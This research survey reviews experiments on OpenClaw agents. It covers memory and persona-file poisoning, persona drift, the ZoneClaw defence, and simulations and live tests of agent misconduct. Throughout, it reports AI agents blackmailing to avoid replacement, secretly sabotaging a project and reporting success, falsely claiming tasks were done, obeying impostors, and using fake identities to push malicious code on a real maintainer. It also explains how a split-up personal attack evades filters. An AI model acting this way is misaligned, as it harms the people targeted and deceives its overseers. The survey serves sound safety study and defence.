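In a laboratory, researchers can change one of an agent's files, keep everything else the same and see what the agent does in a later session. Most of these experiments are about security. The researchers plant text in the agent's files, as an outsider might, then count how often the agent does something harmful. There is much less research on persona drift, which comes from the agent's own edits.

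### Capability, identity and knowledge

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, divide OpenClaw's persistent state by what each part does:

- Capability is what the agent can do, and covers its skills, including any scripts that come with them.
- Identity is who the agent is, how it should behave and whom it serves. It covers SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md.
- Knowledge is what the agent has learned, which OpenClaw keeps in MEMORY.md.

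The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with a working Gmail account, local files and the payment service Stripe, kept in test mode so that no money moved. They chose 12 harmful outcomes. Half were leaks of private information, such as a passport scan, and half were actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunding customers or sending an email that ends a contract. They owned all the accounts involved.

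In each test, the researchers first got false or malicious material into the agent's state. Then, usually in a new session, they sent an ordinary-looking request that would cause harm if the agent relied on that material. For example, an agent with unaltered files asked for confirmation before issuing a batch of refunds. After a false note in its memory described such refunds as routine, it issued them without asking. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without confirmation, and they checked the result outside the chat, for instance in Stripe's records.

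| Model | Unaltered state | Altered capability | Altered identity | Altered knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| Average | 24.6% | 68.3% | 64.3% | 74.4% |

Altering a single part of the agent's state more than doubled the rate of harmful outcomes in every case except Gemini 3.1 Pro with altered capability, where the rate nearly doubled. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the design of the agent, whichever model it runs on. That is fair, but the choice of model still mattered a great deal, as altered identity files led to harm in 85 per cent of tests with Sonnet 4.5 and 33 per cent with Opus 4.6.

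Half of the knowledge tests put the false claim in the current conversation instead of in a file. Once the claim was in place, Opus 4.6 acted on it in 40 per cent of tests when it came from the conversation and in 80 per cent when it came from MEMORY.md. GPT-5.4 acted on it at nearly the same rate either way. Some models therefore seem to give a claim more weight when it comes from their own notes.

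To attack through identity files, the attacker had to get the agent to edit a file and then to act on the new text. Opus 4.6 accepted 65.4 per cent of the requested edits and was especially reluctant to change AGENTS.md. When the researchers made the edits directly, it acted on 60.8 per cent of them. An agent that edits its persona on its own initiative already carries out the first step.

These results provide little evidence about character, however. The worked example of an identity attack adds a false backup address to USER.md, and the published rates combine SOUL.md with the other identity files. None of the 12 outcomes was an attack on a person's reputation. The researchers planted the memory and identity edits by prompting the agent, so the rates apply only to attackers who can already get such a request to it.

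### Blocking the edits

Wang and colleagues also tried adding a rule to AGENTS.md requiring the agent to show its owner any lasting change and wait for approval. The share of malicious edits that agents made fell from 87.0 to 5.0 per cent on average. But the share of legitimate edits they made also fell, from 100 per cent to at most 13.2 per cent for any model. The researchers see a trade-off between an agent's ability to learn and its safety. Their test seems to have counted edits still awaiting approval as blocked, so an owner who answers the agent's questions would probably lose fewer legitimate edits than these figures suggest.

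Other written defences worked less consistently. General safety principles in AGENTS.md reduced the success rate of identity attacks on Sonnet 4.5 from 85.4 to 49.2 per cent. A checklist for risky actions reduced it to 9.2 per cent, but only if the researchers loaded it at the start of the session. When they only installed it, the agent did not open it on its own, and the rate was 76.2 per cent. Even with the checklist loaded, 63.8 per cent of capability attacks succeeded, because a script can run without the model reading it.

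### From a background check to a later session

An attacker can mislead an agent without contacting it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent that reads a misleading post during a heartbeat will save the claim and repeat it to its owner in a later session. The owner may never see the post, and the saved note may not show where the claim came from.

The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook so that no real agents would read the false posts. Their five agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and differed only in SOUL.md. The posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, promoted fictional financial services with undisclosed weaknesses, or cited academic papers that didn't exist. None contained hidden commands. The researchers later asked each agent a question on the same subject as the false posts, and another model judged whether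 the agent had passed on the bad advice without a warning.

They first asked the question in the same session. When a community moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the agent with a bold persona was misled in 61.1 per cent of tests and the sceptical one in 16.7 per cent. The agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, and anyone with several accounts can fake agreement. The gap between the two agents is direct evidence that the text of SOUL.md can change an agent's conduct, although here it changed how easily the agent believed a stranger.

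Next, the researchers asked the agent to save what it had learned, ended the session, and asked it the question in a new session. They varied how strongly they worded the request to save. In one version the agent had read only the misleading post, and in another it had browsed a feed where one post in twenty was misleading. The table gives the results for agents without web search.

| Request to save | Claim saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Claim saved, mixed feed | Misled later, mixed feed |
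|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit request to review the session and update MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The figures were highest when the agent read one post and its owner then asked for a thorough update of its memory, which is an unusual situation. With the mixed feed, which is closer to ordinary use, the later effect never exceeded 18 per cent. Web search reduced the highest rates from 75.6 to 42.2 per cent for the single post and from 17.8 to 11.1 per cent for the mixed feed.

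No agent saved a false claim without a request from its owner, but the test didn't cover weeks of unattended running. Over that time, the agent's regular review of its notes or the saving step in a long conversation could lead it to save a false claim without being asked.

The experiments used the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. A fix proposed in February would remove heartbeats from the transcript when there was nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as background checks share a session with the owner's conversation. OpenClaw's default check still shares that session.

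The experiments show that text from a site like Moltbook can reach an agent's files and affect later sessions. This makes it more plausible that Moltbook influenced MJ Rathbun's persona, as the operator suggested. But the researchers measured whether factual claims in posts reached memory, not whether a post urging agents to stand up to humans would end up in SOUL.md.

### Dividing memory into zones

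Ma and colleagues designed ZoneClaw to let an agent remember a claim without acting on it. ZoneClaw divides memory into three zones:

- The policy zone contains the rules for using memory. The user writes it, and the agent cannot change it.
- The trusted zone contains facts that the user has approved or that the agent has checked against approved tools or official sources.
- The untrusted zone contains claims from emails, web pages and posts, together with their origin.

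ZoneClaw also splits the agent into four roles. An observer reads outside material and records claims in the untrusted zone, but cannot take outward actions. A gatekeeper compares those claims with the other two zones and decides whether to promote any to the trusted zone. A planner and an executor carry out the user's tasks without seeing the untrusted zone.

Suppose someone claims in an email that all future reports should also go to a new address. The observer records the claim, but the gatekeeper finds nothing in the policy or trusted memory to support it, so it doesn't move the claim into trusted memory. When the user later asks for a report, the executor sends it only to the usual recipients.

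In half of the tests, the attacker tried to add a secret recipient to the agent's messages, and in the other half, to make the agent consult a false source. Across four models, the attacker succeeded in 372 of 480 trials (77.5 per cent) against ordinary OpenClaw and in 6 of 480 (1.25 per cent) against ZoneClaw. All six successes against ZoneClaw were in trials with GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.7-Plus, and none were in the 240 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

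With ZoneClaw, the agent completed the user's task in 458 of the 480 trials (95.4 per cent). The loss of usefulness is clearest in the secret-recipient tests, because that attack can succeed while the agent still completes the task. With Sonnet 4.6, ordinary OpenClaw completed 59 of 60 of these tasks and ZoneClaw completed 55. Ma and colleagues traced some of the loss to the handoff from planner to executor. In the false-source tests, ZoneClaw produced 59 correct results out of 60, compared with 12 for ordinary OpenClaw. ZoneClaw is slower because its roles work one after another, but it used the fewest tokens of the defences compared.

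A gatekeeper could get a perfect security score by refusing everything, so the researchers gave it three harmless facts in each of 30 trials. It promoted all three every time. In another 30 trials, it never promoted a malicious instruction. Attackers who knew how ZoneClaw worked also failed in all 30 attempts, but those attempts covered only one email scenario and one model. The prototype relies on separate prompts and tool permissions for each role and does not use the operating system to enforce the zones.

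Zoning might not stop persona drift, because the gatekeeper is meant to judge outside claims. A lesson such as MJ Rathbun's "Fight back" is the agent's own conclusion about something that happened to it, and Ma and colleagues did not test such lessons. An owner could put the persona in the policy zone, where the agent couldn't change it, but that would be the same as locking the file.

### How much the persona text matters

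Drift matters only if the wording of a persona file affects how an agent behaves. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents on the real Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five, including one with OpenClaw's default files, ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in SOUL.md.

An agent with a terse persona averaged 9 words per post or comment, and one with an explanatory persona averaged 261. The researchers also counted phrases that often signal disagreement. They found 32.7 per 100 sentences for an argumentative agent and 10.8 for the default agent.

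This was a crude measure of disagreement, because the list of phrases included "but" and "however", which are also common in polite posts. Each persona had only one agent. Each session for these agents also began with an instruction to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", which probably strengthened the effect. Still, a combative file clearly produced a more argumentative agent, as one would expect from MJ Rathbun's case.

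Wilson and colleagues prevented the agents from writing to SOUL.md to avoid drift. They cite Shambaugh's account as a documented case of drift, but Shambaugh treated drift as only one of two possible explanations. Because the agents couldn't edit the file, the study can't show what they would have written.

A persona can disappear even if nobody edits it. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an agent called Paul that ran on a customised version of OpenClaw. After a series of heartbeats, the agent began to treat Paul as someone else and claimed that it couldn't message its user on Discord, where they were already talking.

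Fraile Navarro traced the problem to a software fault. The framework supplied the persona when a session began but not when it resumed. He had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had worn the persona away, but the problem never appeared in 46 tests where the model received the persona text on every turn. When he reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of 20 where the persona was always present. Putting the text back fixed the problem in all 10 sessions where he tried it.

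Paul's persona file had nothing wrong with it, so inspecting it would not have revealed the problem. The chat could also be misleading. Of 18 agents that had gone back to talking normally after a correction from the user, only one still identified itself as Paul. The others identified themselves as Claude, the underlying model's usual identity. In this case, losing the persona made the agent confused and unresponsive, not hostile. OpenClaw has since changed its default so that the model receives the persona on every turn.

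### What agents write about themselves

The experiment closest to persona drift so far is a simulation, *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which placed 25 agents in a desert where they needed water to survive. Each agent had a fixed copy of its original "soul file" and another it could revise. Once an agent had gathered enough important memories, the software showed it both copies and prompted it to say whether it had changed. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, their personas ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless, and no attacker took part.

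The agents added 111 moral boundaries to their files over nine runs. The largest group, 27, concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In a separate set of three shorter runs, only 8 of 75 agents revised their files. Ruthless agents gained a few rules that protected others, so the small overall change was towards a milder character.

Ng and colleagues caution that they measured what the agents wrote about themselves and did not establish whether their actions changed. Showing an agent its old and new personas side by side may prompt it to report some moral growth. Agents that died early had no chance to revise anything, and the study had no comparison group without personas.

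Two other experiments let models revise their own instructions. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) covers 54 runs in which six models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as stated values in most runs of every model and in some cases persisted through more than 100 revisions. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary for over 100 rounds, but a judge comparing successive versions couldn't tell its changes apart.

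*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) comes closest to comparing locked and editable files. The researchers gave coding agents a set of values, such as openness or conservation, and let some agents edit those values as they worked. The gap between the best and worst average scores was three times as wide with fixed values as with editable ones. Editing hurt the agents that began with openness and helped those that began with conservation. The agents' statements of their values also became longer and more specific to the task. The experiment ran each variant ten times and measured programming scores, but did not measure how agents treat people.

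In these studies, the agents' files moved, if anything, towards the model's usual values or the job at hand. This doesn't support the idea that agents generally become hostile when they can edit themselves. But unlike MJ Rathbun, these agents didn't have their work rejected in public, and they had no blog where they could complain about it.

It is also unclear whether restoring an old persona file would undo the effects of drift. In the pilot study *Layered Mutability* (2026), restoring an agent's original prompt did not restore its original responses. The agent still had 50 memories from after the edit, which may have sustained the change, but its responses may also have differed because any change in context affects what a model writes. The pilot had no condition that separated these explanations. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports a related problem within single sessions. Long coding transcripts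 shifted the manner of many of the 23 models it covers, and summarising the transcript did not reliably reverse the shift. The transcripts were not the models' own, so it is unknown how far a model's own history would have the same effect.

### An experiment that would test persona drift

No published experiment appears to have let agents revise their personas over many sessions and measured whether they became more hostile to people. A suitable experiment would use identical agents on the same model, each with a blog and an account on a private copy of GitHub. Half could edit their SOUL.md freely, while the operating system would prevent the other half from changing theirs. All of them would submit the same code and receive the same rejections from scripted maintainers over, say, 20 sessions, with heartbeats in between. Judges who didn't know which group an agent belonged to would then rate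 its public posts for personal attacks and false accusations.

Researchers would have to lock AGENTS.md for both groups, because an agent with a locked persona could otherwise write "Fight back" there and carry the same attitude into every later session. They could leave ordinary memory editable, since both groups would then remember the rejections.

Running the test with two starting personas, OpenClaw's default and a combative one like MJ Rathbun's, would help separate Shambaugh's explanations. If agents with the combative persona attacked maintainers equally often with locked and editable files, the starting text would be enough to explain the attacks. If agents with the default persona became hostile only when they could edit it, that would be good evidence of drift. The researchers could then copy the final persona files into new agents with empty memories and reject their code once.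 If the new agents were hostile too, that would show that the change was stored in the persona file, not just in memory. *Layered Mutability* could not establish this.

The experiment would need many agents, because attacks are probably rare. Let p₁ be the share of agents with locked files that publish an attack, and p₂ the share with editable files. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

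n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 1 per cent of locked agents and 5 per cent of editable ones attacked someone, an experiment would need about 280 agents in each group to detect the difference. If the rates were ten times lower, it would need about 2,900. Wilson and colleagues used one agent for each persona, and Ng and colleagues used 25 in each run.

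## Experiments on hostile and deceptive conduct by models

Most experiments on whether models act against people change the agent's circumstances rather than its files. Researchers give a model a goal and some tools, add a person who obstructs the goal, and record whether the model lies, makes threats or commits sabotage. The early experiments were set in fictional offices, but in July 2026, agents in one test reached a real open-source maintainer.

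### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model working for a fictional company learned that the company planned to replace it and that the person responsible was having an affair. The main finding, quoted by Willison, was that models from every developer at least sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar conduct when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

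The researchers called the setting contrived. They had given the model a secret to exploit and removed the acceptable alternatives, so the 96 per cent figure does not estimate how likely an ordinary office assistant is to blackmail someone.

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. It attributes the earlier results mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no tool use. But a model can do well on this test and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

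*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an independent rerun of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. The models refused the espionage outright. In the blackmail scenario they refused or hedged, and some answers hit the length limit partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

### Newer simulations

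In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such scenarios. In one, the model was a research agent on a fictional project to remove another model's ability to report on itself. The workplace messages showed that the agent had objected twice and that the project lead had then restricted its posting rights.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one run it replaced the project's data with zeros, so the procedure did nothing, and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never interfered secretly, although all of them sometimes interfered openly.

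The simulation supplied the quarrel with the project lead as old messages rather than having Gemini take part in it, and Gemini continued from those messages. An OpenClaw agent reads about its own past in files in much the same way, so a recorded grievance could plausibly affect what it does next.

In a second scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run the model helped him hide the payment from investors. In another it reported him to the company's lawyer and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. Because the model failed in opposite ways across runs, it is risky to infer a model's character from a single act.

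Lynch and colleagues advise against using their results to rank models. They searched for striking failures and adjusted the sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found a version in which it would fail. In 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, its output mentioned that it might be in a test. Gemini hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too few runs to show whether suspicion of a test affected the concealment.

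### Live agents among strangers

For *Agents of Chaos* in February 2026, Bau Lab gave six OpenClaw agents their own real mailboxes and acquaintances, which the simulated agents had lacked. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each also had its own virtual machine and memory files, and took part in group chats on Discord. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them.

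The agents ran with fewer restrictions than in a normal installation. They could use the command line freely, and strangers could message them directly, against OpenClaw's security advice. The researchers wanted to show that certain failures could happen and did not estimate how often they do.

The case most like the matplotlib attack came just after the two weeks. A researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, claimed that a named person was trying to harm him, and told Ash to spread the word. Without checking the claim, Ash emailed it to its contacts and tried to post it on Moltbook, where its account was suspended. Unlike MJ Rathbun, which did its own research on Shambaugh, Ash got both the accusation and the order to spread it from a person.

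Another agent refused to give a researcher a social security number from an email in its fictional owner's mailbox. When the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it unredacted, including the number, bank details and medical information.

Ash also made false reports about its own work. A researcher asked it to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for that, so it wiped its local email setup and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the message still in the online mailbox. Another time, Ash removed people's names from its memory files and assured them that "the record is gone", although the names were still in the current conversation. Both statements misled the people who relied on them, though a poor grasp of its own software is enough to explain why Ash made them.

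The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them:

- Ash gave a researcher who claimed to be short of time a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the contents of nine.
- A researcher changed his display name to the owner's. Ash caught this in the original channel by checking his account number. In a new private channel, where it couldn't see the earlier exchange, it believed him and deleted its own memory and persona files.
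- Ash agreed to follow a "constitution" in an online document that a researcher could edit. It refused the researcher's harmful additions about half the time, but gave in each time after he reworded them. It removed members from the Discord server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down.

In other cases, the agents refused. One would not forge an email's sender, even when the researcher made the request sound harmless. Another declined to alter stored emails, and a third rejected more than 14 variations on fake system commands and role-play.

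A researcher prompted the harmful act in each of these cases, and none of the agents retaliated against the person pressuring it. When someone berated Ash for naming him in a public post, it apologised, offered one concession after another and agreed to leave the server. The agents also rarely scheduled work for themselves and usually asked for instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently. MJ Rathbun behaved in almost the opposite way. But the agents differed from MJ Rathbun in model, owner and history, so the comparison can't show the effect of a combative persona.

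### False reports under pressure

Agents also give false reports when nobody is trying to trick them. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes tests of how 11 agents reported to the user after meeting obstacles. Some guessed at results, concealed failures or made up documents. Telling the agents not to do this helped only a little, and requiring strict output formats and assigning several tasks at once made the problem worse.

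Two later benchmarks measure the effect of pressure by comparing matched cases. *DecepEval* (2026) has 1,532 cases from 28 professional settings, each in a neutral version and one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict. For a given model, the effect of the addition is

Δ = d₁ − d₀

where d₀ is the rate of deception in the neutral cases and d₁ the rate in the altered ones. The model and the underlying task stay the same, so a consistent difference probably comes from the addition. Across nine models, the additions increased deception even in those that seldom deceived in neutral cases.

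*AgentDecept* (2026) compares what an agent reports with a record of what it did. It tests nine models on 477 cases with added pressure, each paired with a matched control. For most models, the most common form of deception was outright falsification, such as claiming to have finished a task after the attempt had failed. Deception was concentrated in cases where someone in authority gave an order or where a tool or file was corrupted.

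These results matter for operators who, like MJ Rathbun's, follow an agent by reading its own summaries. However, both benchmarks define "deception" as a report that conflicts with the known facts, and such a conflict doesn't show whether the model was trying to mislead anyone.

### The UK test that reached a real maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested seven models on a hacking challenge in a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, records that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

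Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The five remaining models took no such action in their 44 combined runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, then used several fake identities it had created to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

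Like MJ Rathbun, this agent pressured a volunteer whose approval it needed. It was more deceptive than MJ Rathbun, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the agent's conduct to its pursuit of the task it was given.

AISI's choices contributed to the rule-breaking. The instructions did not rule out social engineering or using the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. An impossible task may well push a model towards breaking rules, but agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge.

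### Replaying the attack

AISI couldn't at first tell how far the agent had believed its targets were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the case with simulated tools to find out. They stopped the transcript just before the agent submitted its code and had the software summarise the work so far. Then they added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They kept the model, the task and the earlier work the same.

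The researchers started Mythos 5 from each edited summary and either let it continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. After about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When allowed to continue, however, it carried on with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An explicit ban therefore worked far better than facts that implied the attack was out of bounds.

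Mythos 5 often justified the attack with poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded finishing the task, though they had no access to the training data to confirm this.

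They then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its reasoning text.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
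| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked too difficult. The newer Claude models' low rates are also hard to interpret, because those models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate may instead overstate its willingness to attack, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it may therefore have treated the attack as harmless.

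### The missing persona comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the persona. The benchmarks vary pressure and opportunity, AISI's replays vary what the model knows about its target, and *Agents of Chaos* varies nearly everything at once. Experiments that change only the persona text and count lies or attacks on people are hard to find. The two OpenClaw experiments that changed only SOUL.md come closest, but they measured argumentativeness and gullibility.

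Researchers could fill the gap by running each pair of *DecepEval* cases under a default and a combative persona file. Write d with two subscripts, the first for the persona (0 for default, 1 for combative) and the second for pressure (0 without, 1 with). The extra effect of pressure on the combative agent is then

I = (d₁₁ − d₁₀) − (d₀₁ − d₀₀)

Suppose pressure increased deception from 5 to 10 per cent under the default persona and from 6 to 30 per cent under the combative one. The interaction, I, would be 24 − 5 = 19 percentage points. An agent with the combative persona would look almost harmless in a calm test (6 per cent against 5) but would deceive much more often under pressure (30 per cent against 10). That would fit an agent that submitted code without incident and then attacked a maintainer who rejected it. The same design could measure hostility if judges counted personal attacks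 instead of false reports.

### From the laboratory to a hobbyist's agent

The types of failure in these experiments are more likely to apply to home agents than the percentages are. *Agents of Chaos* used a framework and models that a hobbyist could choose, so its lessons about obeying strangers and reporting unfinished work as complete apply fairly directly to an agent that strangers can message. It doesn't show how often such failures occur in normal use, because 20 researchers were trying to break its agents, and few owners face that.

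AISI's configuration is much further from home use. AISI notes that the models are not commercially available in the form it tested, and a hacking challenge, unlike a hobbyist's request to fix bugs, gives an agent a reason to look for ways into other people's systems. Rates in the same scenarios also ranged from 0 to 60 per cent, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several models.

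The models in these experiments were also usually under more pressure than MJ Rathbun. They faced replacement, an impossible task or a project they had supposedly opposed for weeks. MJ Rathbun had one small pull request rejected and could have moved on to another project. If it acted without an order from its operator, either its persona made it quicker to retaliate or models need less provocation than most of these experiments involved. The experiments can't show which explanation is right.

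Weaker monitoring makes the problem worse when people run agents at home. In AISI's test, unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and continued until an alert about unusual network traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. MJ Rathbun's operator let the agent run for another six days.

A home agent also meets far more occasions for trouble than one run of an experiment. If the chance of misconduct on each occasion is q, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one case in n occasions is

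P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving on each occasion, a test of 20 runs would find no misbehaviour about 82 per cent of the time. Over 100 occasions, the agent would have a 63 per cent chance of misbehaving at least once. These figures assume that the occasions are independent, which may not be true for an agent that saves lessons such as "Fight back".

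## How far safeguards in the model constrain these agents

Shambaugh doubts that AI companies can do much about agents like the one that attacked him. He argued in his first post that no central actor can shut them down, because they run on a mix of commercial and open models and people have already installed the free software on hundreds of thousands of computers. The blogger Theahura, writing in 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, similarly sees no obvious way to intervene because everything runs on local hardware and software.

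OpenClaw runs locally but has no language model of its own, and most operators rent access to one. The company providing the model therefore usually processes everything the agent reads and writes, and it can refuse a request or close the account. However, it might not recognise a personal attack in time to stop it.

### The layers

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon, and to follow broader values such as honesty. They also train it to rank instructions by source. The system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the model should treat text fetched by a tool as information, not as an order.

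The provider adds three more layers. Filters check requests and answers as they pass and can block them. The provider also monitors for patterns across many requests from one account. If it suspects a violation, it can act against the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists warnings, slower service, suspension and termination as possible penalties.

| Layer | When it acts | Present when an open-weight model runs at home |
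|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals and values | While the model writes | Yes |
| Instruction priority | While the model weighs its input | Yes |
| Provider filters | As a request arrives or an answer leaves | No |
| Usage monitoring | During or after use, across requests | No |
| Account bans | After a suspected violation | No |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its parameters, so an operator who runs one at home can remove even the first two layers of safeguards.

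### Four ordinary steps

The attack on Shambaugh had four steps: the agent read his public record, formed an opinion of him, wrote a post and published it.

In the first step, the agent looked up Shambaugh's contributions on GitHub and searched the internet for personal information about him. A new contributor might check the same GitHub record to see what changes a maintainer tends to accept, and people routinely look up strangers online. The second step produced only text. People ask language models every day whether somebody has treated them fairly, and "he applied the rule inconsistently" is an acceptable answer.

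Writing a critical post about a named person is also common; customers, theatre critics and political bloggers all do it. The agent then published the post with the tools it already used for its blog. A publishing command mostly contains a file name and a destination, so the command alone shows almost nothing about the person the post is about.

Soon after Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected its code, the agent looked into his past, accused him in public and posted a link to the accusation under his decision. A filter that checks each answer separately would miss this sequence. It would probably also miss the invented quotation, because nothing in the post shows that Shambaugh never wrote those words.

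The model was better placed than a simple filter to detect the attack. The framework sends all of the session's messages and results with every call. Unless the agent had started a new session or the framework had replaced the earlier part with a summary, the model had probably received the rejection, the research and the accusation together by the time the agent published. A simple filter might fail because the attack was divided into harmless-looking steps, but that doesn't explain why a model that had received the whole session failed to detect it.

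### What each layer could have done

The persona file contained no jailbreak, which suggests that the attack fell outside what the model had been trained to refuse. An operator needs a jailbreak only for requests that a model has learned to refuse, such as the drug recipe that Shambaugh mentions. Developers can't train a model to refuse to criticize named people without making it useless for reviews, complaints and journalism.

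Instruction priority probably didn't help either. It settles conflicts between instructions, and here the instructions agreed. The persona file encouraged the agent to push back, and the operator had told it to respond without asking. The main opposing rule, matplotlib's requirement for a human in the loop, reached the agent as text from a website. A model that resists prompt injection treats such text as information rather than as a command. It should still respect a project's rules, but that takes good judgement about other people's interests, which a ranking of instructions doesn't supply.

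Provider filters may not have checked for this kind of harm. Anthropic says its real-time safeguards cover "select domains", and it offers adjusted access to customers in cyber security and the life sciences. A blog post about a charting library falls outside both fields.

Monitoring could in principle have linked the research to the accusation, and the agent's steady activity through the night would have been easy to spot. But many harmless agents also work through the night, so a provider would need another reason to look closely at this one.

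A ban would have come too late to prevent the post, which was online within about two hours of the pull request, but it could have shortened the six days that the agent kept running. Shambaugh had no simple way to request a ban, because he didn't know which company to contact, and a GitHub username doesn't identify a customer of an AI provider. A provider that still had its logs could have searched them for the text of the published post.

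The model's training would probably still have led the agent to refuse a request for a weapon, but only the persona file had a rule that clearly applied to a personal attack. The most relevant line in that file was "Don't be an asshole". A reader called Nenad N, who was promoting his own agent framework, commented under Shambaugh's post that the agent's entire safety layer was in the persona file. He overlooked the model's training, but he was close to the truth about personal attacks.

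### What Anthropic prohibits

Nobody has publicly identified the model that wrote the post, so Anthropic's rules may not have applied to it. They do show what one large provider forbids. Anthropic's current policy prohibits using its products to shame, bully or harass individuals, to spread misleading information about a person, or to compile a dossier on someone to harass them. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

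The post about Shambaugh would very probably break the first two rules. The third is less clear, because the agent collected personal information about Shambaugh but its aim is open to dispute. Anthropic also holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems, so an operator who never read the post would still be responsible for it, although the penalty would be losing access to Claude.

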